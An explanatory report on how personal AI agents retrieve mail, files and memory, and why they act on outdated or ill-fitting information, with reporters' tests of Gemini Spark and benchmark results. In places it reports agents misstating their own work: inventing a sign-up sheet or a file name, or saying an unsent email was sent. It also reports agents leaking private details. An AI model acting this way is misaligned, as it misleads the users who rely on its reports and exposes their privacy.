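# Reliability of personal AI agents: outdated context and execution errors in email, documents and cloud storage

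## How a personal agent carries out a request

A personal agent is an AI system that reads a user's accounts and files and takes actions in them on the user's behalf. It can search a mailbox, open a document, add an event to a calendar or send a message. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and a large language model interprets it. This is the same kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it takes in text and produces text. A chatbot stops once it has produced an answer. As *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains, an agent runs the model in a loop, so it can take further steps without the user watching. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email as an example: a chatbot helps to word a reply to a coworker, while an agent can in theory receive the coworker's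 message, work out a reply and send it.

The best-known personal agents in late 2026 differ mainly in where they run and what they can reach.

Google launched Gemini Spark in May 2026 and renamed it Tasks in October. On 17 November, the company made it free in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). It can access Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar, Contacts and Photos, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Users can also link more than 50 outside services, such as OpenTable. Every connection stays off until the user turns it on, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

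Meta released Muse in the United States in September. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud that serves only one user, and it can control that user's email, calendar or health information on command (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). OpenAI released its agents, called dots, later that month. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser and can use over 4,000 apps through plugins. The user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

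OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own machines. It has full access to the machine, uses another company's language model, such as Claude or Gemini, and connects to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) reported more than 220,000 installed copies and called it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026.

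### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks any of these products on Friday to "email my sister the current address for Saturday's dinner". On Monday the host, Priya, had written to the user that the dinner would be at her flat, 14 Alder Street. On Thursday she had written again to say that her kitchen had flooded and everyone should come to Marta's at 9 Quay Road instead. The mailbox also holds a restaurant's confirmation of another Saturday dinner a month earlier, and the address book holds two people called Leila, one of whom is the sister.

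The agent first has to interpret the user's sentence, which leaves out a lot. It must match "my sister" to an email address, "Saturday" to a date, and "dinner" to one of several events. "Current" implies that the address may have changed and that a later message counts for more than an earlier one. The model can work these things out only from its context, which is all the text it can see when it answers or acts. On Friday the context starts with the user's sentence, the company's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions. Priya's messages are still in the mailbox and can't affect the result until software copies them into the context.

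The model gets information into its context with a tool call, a structured command that makes software do something, such as search mail or create an event. The model writes a short text in a fixed format that names the tool, here a mail search, and gives a value for each of its fields, here perhaps the words "dinner" and "Saturday" and an earliest date. The software around the model recognises the format, runs the search under the user's permissions and adds the results to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces the next step, which may be a second search, a command to open a message, or a reply to the user. The dinner request needs at least four tool calls, to search for the event, open the right message, look up the sister and send the email.

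A mail search usually returns a list of senders, subjects and opening lines. The agent chooses which messages to open, and this choice can affect whether it gets the right answer. If it opens Monday's message, finds an address there and stops, it has an answer and no sign that anything is wrong. If it also opens Thursday's message, it can draft the right email, saying that dinner is at Marta's, 9 Quay Road.

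To send the message, the agent makes another tool call, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. Mail software checks little beyond whether the call is correctly formatted, so it will deliver a message addressed to the wrong Leila.

Most products have a person approve a draft before the agent sends it. Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, makes a purchase or submits a web form. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a similar check before emails and purchases. Users can also let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also distinguishes between reading and acting. The check protects only users who leave it on. Muse gave a Toronto man's home address to a stranger after the man had granted it an "always allow" permission.

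Finally, the agent reports back, which may take only one sentence in the chat ("I've sent Leila the address"). The products also keep a more detailed record. Spark has a panel that lists the completed, current and planned steps and the files it read or updated. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Spark's confirmation also includes a link for undoing an action, but the link only opens the relevant Google service, where the user makes the change by hand. This helps with a calendar entry but does little for an email that the sister has already read.

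### How retrieval works

Retrieval means selecting stored items and placing them in front of the model before it answers or acts. Agents need it because a person's files do not fit into the model's context. In January 2026, Google launched a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Google data. The model behind it at launch, Gemini 3, had a context of one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on the feature, states that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that "by orders of magnitude". Taken literally, this means a hundredfold or more, so the model could see at most about one per cent of the material at a time.

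The older way to choose that one per cent is keyword search, which returns items containing given words. It is fast and exact, and works well for names, booking numbers and street addresses. But a search for "dinner" misses a message in which Priya writes only "see you all at Marta's on Saturday".

Embeddings get round this. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a trained model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each text as a point in space, with "dinner", "supper" and "meal at ours" close together and "tax return" far off. The retrieval software computes an embedding for the request and compares it with the embeddings of the stored items. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

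similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists ensures that only their direction affects the result, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The software then ranks the items by score and passes the top few to the model. For example, Monday's message might score 0.82 against the dinner request, the old restaurant confirmation 0.80, and Thursday's message 0.74, because most of Thursday's text is about a flooded kitchen. These scores are invented, but the pattern is common. If only the top two items go into the context, even a very capable model never receives the mention of Quay Road. The score measures how closely a text resembles the request, not whether the text is still true, so an agent that needs the newest version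 must use something else to find it, such as the message dates or a second search.

OpenAI lets some apps connected to ChatGPT sync their content, so that an index exists before the user asks anything. This makes answers faster, but a search covers only what the last sync copied and may miss a message that arrived ten minutes ago.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature combines several of these methods, and Spark uses it as one of its sources. Venkatachary illustrates the process with a request similar to the dinner one, for a list of restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model sends search commands to a retrieval engine, first for the trip in recent emails and then for related material such as past restaurant reservations. The engine searches by embeddings, which Google calls dense retrieval. A further step, "context packing", picks out suitable pieces of information and synthesises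 them into the model's working memory. The paper does not explain how the engine picks them. The word "synthesises" suggests that the model may sometimes read only a condensed version of a message, which could leave out a detail such as "instead" or "new address".

According to the paper, Gemini may retrieve only a fraction of the relevant information, treat a future deadline as past, or label a sibling as a friend, which would be enough to make a request to email "my sister" fail. Venkatachary reports that these errors occur in Google's own testing but doesn't say how often.

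### Agent memory

Agents also draw on memory, which consists of notes about the user that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. OpenClaw stores the facts, preferences and habits it has learned in a plain text file on the owner's machine, which makes them easy to inspect. According to Wang and colleagues, the software loads this file into the context at the start of every session, next to the user's request, and the agent adds to it on its own as it works. The owner can also edit the file. Muse keeps comparable notes, and Meta says that it can act on a detail the user mentioned only once and that users can tell it to "forget" particular things. When ChatGPT's Memory setting is on, ChatGPT can use eligible information from Gmail, Calendar or Drive to personalise its service, although OpenAI lists some connected sources and types of request that can prevent it from saving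 new memories.

A note in memory is a copy from the day the agent wrote it, whereas each new search of the mailbox can find messages that have arrived since. Suppose the user asked on Tuesday what to bring on Saturday, and the agent noted "Saturday dinner: Priya's, 14 Alder Street". Priya's message on Thursday reaches the mailbox but does not change the note. When the request comes in on Friday, the note is already in the context, so the agent may not search the mailbox. The note probably also lacks the date, sender and surrounding conversation that would help the agent judge it.

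Memory is still useful because it may be the only place where the agent can learn which Leila is the user's sister, since few people write "my sister" in emails to their sister. Such facts seldom change, so a note about them stays accurate for years, while the address of a dinner can go out of date in two days.

### Stale items, ill-fitting items and execution errors

The dinner request can go wrong in several ways, and it helps to have separate names for them.

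A stale item is a retrieved item that was once true of the right subject but has since been replaced or undone. Monday's message is an example because it concerns the right dinner and was correct on Monday. Venkatachary describes a commercial example in which Gemini treats a confirmation email as proof that the user attended an event and misses the later cancellation.

An ill-fitting item is a retrieved item that resembles the request but concerns the wrong person, event or purpose. For example, the restaurant's confirmation from last month is accurate and was never revised, but it is for a different dinner. In Google's testing, Gemini also mixed up people. In one case, it suggested heavy metal concerts to a user because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother.

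An execution error is a mistake in producing, formatting, addressing or saving the output when the needed information was available. For example, the agent reads Thursday's message and drafts an email with Quay Road in it, but sends it to the wrong Leila. Or it leaves the email in the drafts folder and reports that it was sent.

Labelled outputs offer the most opportunities for execution errors. These are outputs whose parts carry names or categories, such as a sorted inbox, a guest list, a table, a named file or a calendar entry. If the user adds "and put it in my calendar", the agent has to fill in a title, a date, a time, a place and perhaps a list of guests. An entry titled "Dinner at Priya's" with the location 9 Quay Road has the right address but the wrong title, and a user who only glances at the title on Saturday evening will go to Alder Street.

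The sister sees only the email, and the same wrong email can have different causes. If it gives 14 Alder Street, the search may have returned Monday's message and missed Thursday's. That is a retrieval problem, and the agent should look for later messages from the same sender before it relies on an address. Alternatively, the agent may have used Tuesday's note without searching at all. A better search engine would not help in that case. The agent would need to date its notes, or check those about passing events against the mailbox.

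Alternatively, the agent may have retrieved the right address but sent the wrong draft. It found Thursday's message and wrote a new draft with Quay Road in it, but in the final tool call it gave the identifier of an unsent draft from Tuesday, which had the old address. Better search or memory would not have prevented this mistake, but a simple comparison of the outgoing text with the new draft would have caught it.

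That comparison is useless in the first two cases, where the outgoing text matches the draft exactly and the draft is wrong. The user may also miss the error at a confirmation prompt, because the email is tidy, goes to the right person and contains a plausible address, and a user who has to ask for the current address may well not remember that it changed. The trail of steps is more informative. If Thursday's message is missing from the items the agent opened, the fault probably lies in the search or in the memory. Otherwise, the fault came later.

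## What reporters found when they tested Gemini Spark on their own accounts

Google demonstrated Spark at its I/O developer conference in May 2026, and reporters soon tried it on their own accounts. They knew who their relatives were and which spreadsheet held the household budget, so they could recognise errors that would look plausible to a stranger. This gave them an advantage over researchers who build an artificial mailbox.

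### Google's demonstrations, repeated at home

In *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*, published on 1 June in The Verge, a technology news site, Peters adapted the requests Google had shown on stage to one household. Google had given Peters free access the week before. Spark then cost at least $99.99 a month, and Google offered it only in the United States and in English.

On stage, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, had asked Spark to compile a team's recent successes into an email in his own style. Peters wanted something harder and asked Spark to draft an email to "my wife" giving the couple's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. Spark had to work out who the wife was and find a spreadsheet whose file name did not contain the word "budget".

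Spark found the wife's address, averaged the monthly grocery totals from the 2026 sheet and left a draft in Gmail. The draft greeted her by her first name, which does not appear in her email address, and closed with a sign-off that the couple use only with each other. Its one flaw was that the average included May, which was not yet over.

Woodward's second demonstration was about a block party. Peters was not planning one but asked Spark the same questions, and the results were much worse. Spark made a table of friends and family that it described as a "highly realistic reference for who is bringing what", although nobody had agreed to bring anything. Peters called its slides about city permits ugly. Its draft email mentioned a shared sign-up sheet that did not exist. When Peters asked for the sheet, Spark took a few minutes to create a spreadsheet and add the link to the draft.

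In the last test, Peters asked Spark to do three things in a single request: create a hot pink calendar event every month ahead of his wife's birthday, email the family about the first episode of the latest season of the television show *Taskmaster*, and write a document on getting a toddler ready for preschool. Spark asked for access to Peters's contacts, which he declined, and finished about four minutes later.

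The calendar events fell on the correct day of each month. The email named the right episode and even included "loool", a spelling Peters uses with friends, but its link led to a trailer. It was addressed to everyone in the immediate family except Peters's wife. Spark had been refused access to contacts, but that does not easily explain the omission, because it had found her address for the grocery email. It may have used different messages to work out who "my family" and "my wife" were. Spark saved the preschool checklist in Drive as requested, but only Peters could open it. When Peters asked Spark to give his wife access, it said it could not currently do that.

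In response to the original requests, Spark made three draft emails, a table, a set of slides, a series of calendar events and a checklist. Peters reported no errors in the content of the events or the checklist. The emails were the most impressive outputs but contained most of the errors. Because they were drafts, Peters could correct them before anyone else read them.

### How an unfinished month changes an average

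The grocery email shows how an agent can read the right cells in the right file, do the arithmetic correctly and still give a misleading answer. Peters did not publish the real figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a household spent $820 in January, $760 in February, $840 in March and $780 in April, an average of $800 a month. On 20 May, the sheet shows $520 for May so far. An agent that treats May as a full month divides the total of $3,720 by five and reports an average of $744, which is $56, or 7 per cent, too low.

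The size of the error depends on the date. If *n* complete months average *m*, and the current month has reached a fraction *f* of that amount, then

reported average = *m*(*n* + *f*) / (*n* + 1)

and the shortfall is *m*(1 − *f*) / (*n* + 1). In the example, *n* is 4 and *f* is 520/800, or 0.65, which gives the $56. With steady spending, the same request on 29 May would be only about $10 too low. Peters ran the test near the end of the month, so the real error was probably small, provided that the sheet was up to date. Early in the year it can be very large. When a tenth of February's spending is in the sheet, the household with an $800 average would appear to spend $440.

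An agent can avoid this by comparing the last column heading with today's date. It can then leave May out, scale it up ($520 in 20 days is equivalent to $806 in 31 days), or keep the figure and say in the email that May is incomplete.

The mistake is easy to overlook. Peters's wife would have seen only one plausible number, and Peters mentioned the May data in the middle of a sentence listing what Spark had done well. 9to5Mac's *Google delivering on Gemini promises means Apple Intelligence can do the same* quoted the whole passage as an example of "scarily good" technology without commenting on the unfinished month.

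The error could also recur. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* suggested that users have Spark build a budget spreadsheet from the latest invoices on their computer and update it on a schedule. If Spark recalculated an average every week without checking the date, spending would seem to fall at the start of each month and recover by the end.

### A karaoke plan, a promo code and a list of articles

Reece Rogers tested Spark for Wired with a karaoke outing. Spark found a real karaoke booking and wrote a five-page plan. As in Peters's grocery test, it did well at finding a specific item in a large account but made errors when it used that item.

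Gemini Spark described Rogers's live-in partner as a "close friend". The mistake resembles one from Google's own testing, in which a sibling was labelled as a friend. Frequent messages, shared bookings and photographs could indicate either a close friend or a partner.

Spark also left the host off the guest list, possibly because it built the list from the invitation's recipients, and the host was the sender. If the agent then used the list to book a restaurant table, for example, the booking would be one seat short.

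The plan also included age rules, although the group was all adults. Finally, Spark failed to book dinner, the part of the evening that required it to take action and not just write.

Gemini Spark gave Sarah Perez of TechCrunch an invalid promo code. Emails and web pages that advertise codes usually remain after the offer ends, so an agent can copy a code perfectly and still be wrong. Often the only sure test is to enter the code at checkout. Perez also asked for five articles and got four. Ordinary software could have caught that error by counting the articles before the agent reported back.

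### The errors by type

The table sorts the errors from the three tests. "Wrong label" covers mistakes in names and categories, including a person missing from a list. "Unfinished action" means the agent left out part of the work. "Missing permission" means the agent lacked the means or the authority to do the work.

| Type | What went wrong | Tester | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
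| Stale item | Promo code did not work | Perez | Try the code before offering it |
| Ill-fitting item | Average counted an unfinished May as a full month | Peters | Compare the last month in the sheet with today's date |
| Ill-fitting item | Link led to a trailer, not the episode | Peters | Open the link and read the title and running time |
| Ill-fitting item | Age rules quoted to adults | Rogers | Check whether anyone in the group is under age |
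| Wrong label | Live-in partner called a "close friend" | Rogers | Ask the user, then store the answer in memory |
| Wrong label | Host missing from the guest list | Rogers | Check the list for the person organising the event |
| Wrong label | Wife missing from an email to the family | Peters | Compare the recipients with relatives found earlier |
| Unfinished action | Email mentioned a sign-up sheet that did not exist | Peters | Require a working link for every document mentioned |
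| Unfinished action | Dinner not booked | Rogers | Look for a confirmation from the restaurant |
| Unfinished action | Four articles delivered, five requested | Perez | Count the items |
| Missing permission | Checklist could not be shared with the user's wife | Peters | Tell the user about the limit when delivering the file |

Some of these classifications are uncertain. The promo code was stale only if it once worked. It was ill-fitting if it was meant for other customers, and it was not retrieved at all if the model made it up. The wife's omission could also be a retrieval failure, if the search for "family" did not return her address.

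Only one of the 11 errors looks like a stale item, but that does not mean that Spark rarely uses old information. Party plans and checklists draw on few facts that have changed, and the testers did not deliberately place old versions of information alongside new ones. Stale items, such as an old phone number, are also harder to notice than the omission of a tester's wife.

### How much weight the tests can bear

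Peters made each of the original requests only once, so the successes show that Spark can do those tasks, but not that it usually does. If an agent could complete the grocery task only one time in five, about one reporter in five would still see it work and might write an equally enthusiastic paragraph. Likewise, Spark left the host off one guest list but might have included the host on a second try. Estimating how often Spark succeeds requires repeating the same requests many times across many accounts, as controlled studies do.

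The test probably favoured Spark. Peters repeated demonstrations that Google had selected, and about two decades of using a Google account had given the agent plenty of material. Spark would find less for a user who keeps documents with one company and email with another. Even so, it did badly on the block party task when given the same questions that Woodward had asked on stage.

In August, after longer use, Singh (2026) reported similar strengths in *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*, praising how Spark gathered information from several sources and verified it "as if it were a meticulous researcher". Singh habitually used it for tasks within Google's own services, but found it more limited than a rival agent, Perplexity Computer.

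Peters kept watching Spark or reading its notifications, although Google advertised it as an agent that works in the background. Peters could have done every task by hand, only more slowly, so Spark's benefit was the time it saved, and checking on it reduced that benefit.

### Earlier tests of Gemini in Gmail and Google's own warnings

Before Spark, reporters had tested Gemini as an assistant inside Gmail and found more basic errors. Gemini presented the previous year's parcels as the latest ones and produced a table of flights in which nearly every detail was wrong.

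The parcels are a clear case of a stale item, since an old delivery notice differs from a new one in little but its date. Spark handled a similar problem better when it took Peters's grocery figures from the 2026 budget. The tasks differ too much to measure the improvement, but the errors in the Spark tests seem harder to spot. A traveller can check a table of flights against the tickets, whereas the grocery average was correct arithmetic on real figures.

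Google had warned of such mistakes when it released its Personal Intelligence feature, four months before it launched Spark. Woodward (2026) wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that extensive testing had not eliminated errors, and that Gemini might struggle with timing and with changes in relationships, such as divorce. It might also "over-personalize" by connecting unrelated topics. In Woodward's example, Gemini might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user goes there only because a son plays.

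The golf photos are accurate and recent, so a newer photo would not correct the mistake. Photos don't show the reason for the visits, so Gemini lacks that information. Gemini made a similar mistake with Rogers's "close friend", where it had evidence that two people were in contact but inferred the wrong reason for it.

Google's remedies depend on the user. Woodward advised people to correct Gemini on the spot ("I don't like golf"), give a bad response a thumbs-down, or regenerate it without personal data. Gemini also tries to explain which information it used, and users can ask if it does not. These steps work well in a chat, where the user reads the mistake straight away, but they help less when the mistake is on page four of a plan or a name is missing from a list.

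### What Google has changed since the tests

Google has removed several of the limits that the testers met, starting with the price and the restriction to one country. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark first expanded beyond the United States on 17 June and opened to American subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan on 16 July. The free version followed in November.

Spark can also act in more places. On 1 July Google began to connect it to OpenTable, which takes restaurant reservations, giving it a direct way to make a booking like the one Rogers did not get. Since November it has also been able to phone American businesses once the user approves a plan for the call. Steele relays an example from Woodward, whose minivan had a warning light on. The agent called two dealerships and found a service appointment that fitted his calendar. An executive's account of his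 own product is weaker evidence than an outside test, but this one describes a finished action of the kind missing from the karaoke plan.

It is less clear whether Spark can now share a private document. On 14 July it gained the ability to edit shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but Peters had asked it to give a new person access to a private file. Google's list of changes up to 17 July does not include that ability, and neither do the later release notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Google does say that users can share files stored in Dropbox through Spark's connection to that service.

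Other changes affect how information reaches the agent. Since 13 July, Spark has been able to search several sources in parallel, which Google presents as an improvement in speed, not accuracy. Since November, users in the United States have been able to forward emails to Gemini and ask it, for example, to add the dates in a batch of school messages to their calendar. Gemini doesn't have to search for forwarded messages, but it may still miss a later message that changes one of the dates unless the user forwards that too. Users can also correct a task by text message while it is running.

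The models have also changed since the errors of May and June. According to release notes collected by Releasebot, paying subscribers got Gemini 4 Argon in October, and the free version of Tasks runs on Hydrogen 4. A newer model may well avoid treating May as a complete month, but it still cannot share a file with another person unless Google has given it a tool for doing so.

Some of the remaining limits are outside Google's control. Gemini identifies itself as an AI on phone calls, and businesses can opt out. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents' access to its platform. Even if an agent finds the right flight and passenger, it may have to leave the booking to the user.

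## Finding the right files and messages

Spark found Peters's budget and Rogers's karaoke booking, but many requests are harder because a personal archive contains many items that resemble the one the user wants. An agent that picks the wrong one can write a fluent answer that cites real sources but is about the wrong person, trip or document.

### Why a search returns the wrong items

The simplest reason an agent retrieves the wrong file is that many unrelated files share words such as "health", "dinner" and "contract". Embeddings do not always distinguish these files. For example, a company's report on health insurance and a runner's diary can both score well for a question about health.

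The right items are also rare. Suppose only five of the 10,000 messages in a mailbox are useful for a request, and the search software correctly rejects 99 per cent of the rest. About 100 useless messages still get through. Even if the software finds all five useful ones, they make up less than 5 per cent of the results and have to outrank the plausible but useless ones to reach the model.

Names also make searching harder. If the address book has two Leilas, a search for "Leila" returns messages from both. One person can appear as "Mum" in a chat, under her full name in a hotel booking and as initials in an email address. The archive also holds records that aren't about its owner, such as a child's vaccinations, a partner's flights or a dog's vet bills.

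Near-duplicates crowd out other results. People keep "Budget", "Budget (1)" and "Budget final", whose texts, and therefore embeddings, are almost identical. If the software passes only five items to the model, four copies of one invitation leave room for only one other item. Ranking by date can help to choose between versions of a file, but it doesn't help to distinguish between two people.

Some requests contain no useful search terms. If a user says "book the usual place for Saturday", probably no message in the mailbox contains the phrase "the usual place". The agent has to look through past bookings for a restaurant that recurs and check who came along, since the user may go to one place with colleagues and another with a sister.

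Even keyword search is less dependable than it looks. *Indaleko* (2026) describes a test on a former medical anthropology student's 26,800 files. In Apple's Finder, the query "Anth 39" returned 272 items and "Anth 394" returned 26. Different search tools also gave different results on the same files, so an agent that relies on a storage service's own search may find a document in one service and miss it in another.

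### Tests on personal archives

*PersonaBench* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of this kind of search. The researchers used a language model to write the conversations, chatbot sessions and purchase histories of fictional people, then asked systems 582 questions about 15 of them. Some questions took two steps, such as "What is my sister's favorite movie?", where a system must first work out who the sister is. The researchers also added irrelevant sessions, up to about 70 per cent of the total. Systems that retrieve some text and then answer from it struggled with personal questions. The study did not test agents that open files, reconsider and search again.

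Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) did test such agents on real files in *HippoCamp*. They interviewed more than 100 people, merged selected participants' files into collections for three fictional owners, and replaced identifying details. Bei Weiwei is a student who makes online content, Adam Turner is a legal executive and Victoria Anne Clarke is a senior financial analyst. Their collections total 42.4 GB in more than 2,000 files, including emails, calendar entries, photographs, videos and voice recordings. The researchers added some public legal and financial documents to Adam's and Victoria's collections because people seldom keep confidential work papers on their own devices.

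The 581 questions are of two types. "Factual retention" questions ask for something the files state or show. One asks which class notes on the maximum flow problem came from and how long the course lasted. Another asks for a photo that meets the Japanese visa rules, so the agent must read the rules in one file and check the owner's pictures against them. "Profiling" questions require the agent to infer the owner's habits or preferences, as in "For the afternoon on October 27, 2025, schedule a good plan for me." Most questions (354) need only one file, but "How long was my last stay in Japan?" has 111 supporting files.

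Yang and colleagues compared nine systems:

- Standard RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, searches once and answers from the results. Self-RAG also grades the results and can rewrite the query if they look poor.
- ReAct and Search-R1 alternate between reasoning and searching.
- The terminal agents use commands to list files, read their text, view them as images and check details such as dates.
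- ChatGPT's agent mode is a commercial product that works through the files with its own tools.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. "Needed files found" is the average share of an answer's supporting files that the system retrieved or cited.

| System | Factual questions correct | Profiling questions correct | All correct | Needed files found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
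| Standard RAG | 27.6% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 69.3% | 5 seconds |
| Self-RAG | 25.3% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 61.3% | 75 seconds |
| ReAct, Qwen3 | 26.7% | 13.5% | 25.3% | 49.8% | 8 minutes |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 20.0% | 33.6% | 74.5% | 14 seconds |
| Search-R1 | 24.8% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 54.2% | 12 seconds |
| Terminal agent, Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.1% | 16.7% | 11.7% | 19.3% | 69 seconds |
| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.7% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 33 seconds |
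| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | 30.0% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 2.3 minutes |
| ChatGPT agent mode | 56.8% | 48.3% | 55.9% | 28.9% | 13 minutes |

Standard RAG found more than two-thirds of the needed files but answered barely a quarter of the questions correctly, so finding the files was only part of the problem. On average, only about a fifth of the files it returned were needed, and the model had to pick out the evidence from among the rest.

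ChatGPT's agent mode shows the reverse. It gave the most correct answers but reported a low share of the needed files. Yang and colleagues suggest that a system may be answering from general knowledge when its accuracy is high relative to its retrieval. Agent mode may also have read more files than the measure counted, because the measure depends on the files a system reports and agent mode often left out file references.

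Accuracy depended as much on whose files were searched as on the method used. ChatGPT's agent mode answered 90.3 per cent of factual questions correctly for Adam, 67.0 per cent for Victoria and 31.2 per cent for Bei. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to Bei's informal files, in which many people appear and roles are unclear. Difficulty reading images and recordings could also explain much of it, because two-thirds of Bei's files are images, videos or audio recordings, while about four-fifths of Adam's and Victoria's are documents.

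The profiling scores rest on only about 60 questions, judging by the published averages. That is 20 per owner, so a single answer moves one owner's score by five points. The researchers also reran attempts that timed out or returned nothing, which a user would have experienced as failures. However, the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### How one question went wrong

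Yang and colleagues traced how several systems handled the question "Based on my records, what do I usually do each week for my health?" The answer was in calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

Standard RAG retrieved Walmart's 2017 annual report and wrongly concluded that the archive held no relevant evidence. The researchers attribute the retrieval error to overlapping words, since company filings also mention health. Filtering by folder or file type before the search might have excluded the report. The conclusion is arguably worse than the bad search result, because a user who is told there are no records has little reason to ask again.

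Search-R1 gave generic health advice even though relevant files were available. Because advice such as exercising regularly is sensible, a user might not notice that it didn't come from any file. Software can catch this error by requiring at least one supporting file for every statement about the user. Search-R1 answered only 5 per cent of all profiling questions correctly.

The terminal agent running GPT-5.2 invented a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt" and then reported that it could not open it. Because the name is plausible and the report sounds like an ordinary technical fault, the user might waste time looking for the journal. This is the easiest of the errors to prevent, because ordinary software can check whether a path exists before the agent mentions the file.

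ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but attributed the routine to the owner's pet. A file check would not have caught this error, because the files existed and the agent had read them. "My" in a request normally means the account holder, but a log entry or a photo of a morning walk may not show whose exercise it records. Spark made a similar mistake when it labeled Rogers's partner a "close friend".

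To prevent such errors, an agent could keep a list of the people and animals in the archive, with their names, addresses and relationships to the owner, and check who each item is about before using it. If an item names nobody, the agent could look for a second source, such as a race entry in the owner's name. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of list, along with a final check that ties each part of the answer to a specific passage. None of the systems they tested had such a final check, so its benefit has not been measured.

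### When the request is indirect

*ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on requests that refer to things indirectly. The researchers, most of them at Apple, invented several people, each with a biography, family and friends, and about two weeks of daily life. Their software generated events first, then the records each event would leave. A theatre outing, for example, produced a shared calendar invitation, an email confirmation and text messages that all agreed with one another. The archive had 622 items, half of them text messages.

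People then wrote requests for 2,413 scenarios. Each scenario has a fixed current time, so "next Friday" means one particular date. A language model simulates the user and can answer the agent's questions, but only with facts the user would know.

The researchers rated each scenario for "referential complexity", the effort needed to work out which people or things it refers to. Requests that name their target rate low, while those with several pronouns or a phrase such as "my last guest" rate high because the agent has to compare contacts, calendar entries and messages to work out who is meant. The table shows task completion scores assigned by another model, GPT-5.1, where 1 is perfect.

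| Model | Low complexity | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-30B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The two best models' scores dropped only slightly on moderately indirect requests, but on the most indirect ones their shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled. Qwen-30B's score fell each time the requests became more indirect. The comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, since requests with vague references may also need more searches or actions.

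These scores are much higher than those in the HippoCamp tests, partly because the archive is much smaller, with 622 short text items, far fewer near-duplicates and no hour-long videos. Finding information was the leading models' strongest skill. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.93 for retrieval and 0.85 for filling in the fields of tool calls that change something, such as a calendar entry.

Xiu and colleagues also included 17 scenarios in which the agent lacked the information to proceed and should have asked. Completion scores fell by 0.15 to 0.41, mostly because agents went ahead without asking. The sample is small, but the behaviour matters for requests like "the usual place". If the bookings point equally to two restaurants, the agent should ask the user which one, because more searching won't settle it.

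### Giving the model everything, or only pieces

A builder could try to avoid retrieval errors by putting the whole archive into the context. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, compared this with other approaches. The researchers derived 200 synthetic users from more than a million anonymised social media interactions, then used GPT-5.5 to generate posts, private messages, chatbot conversations and calendar entries for each user. One user's history is about 400,000 tokens long.

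Besides finding things, the tasks include answering personal questions, ranking posts, summarising an inbox, replying to friends and deciding when to leave personal information out. In one task, "vague memory refind", the agent must recover an old post or message from the user's hazy description.

Models that received the entire history still missed evidence, which accounted for 18 per cent of their failures. Accuracy also tended to dip when the earliest supporting evidence came from the middle of the history. Jiang and colleagues caution that position alone does not explain this pattern, because the oldest facts often recur later in the history, which makes them easier to use.

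A full history also gives the model more opportunities to overshare. An agent recommending a hotel should not mention the user's interest in facial surgery. With the whole history in its context, Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6 per cent of the tests involving a sensitive life event, compared with 6.5 per cent when it worked from a short written profile of the user. GPT-5.5 did not benefit in the same way, and its overall score for restraint was slightly lower with the profile.

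Models that received only parts of the history more often lacked the information they needed. Jiang and colleagues tested Mem0, a commercial memory product that extracts short dated facts from the history and retrieves those closest to the request. Missing information caused 23 per cent of the failures with Mem0 and 22 per cent with the written profile. Retrieved facts could also be out of date. In tests where a short-term interest had expired, GPT-5.5 with Mem0 still relied on it 51.4 per cent of the time, twice the rate with the written profile. A stored fact about a user planning a cruise can still closely match a question about holidays after the cruise is over.

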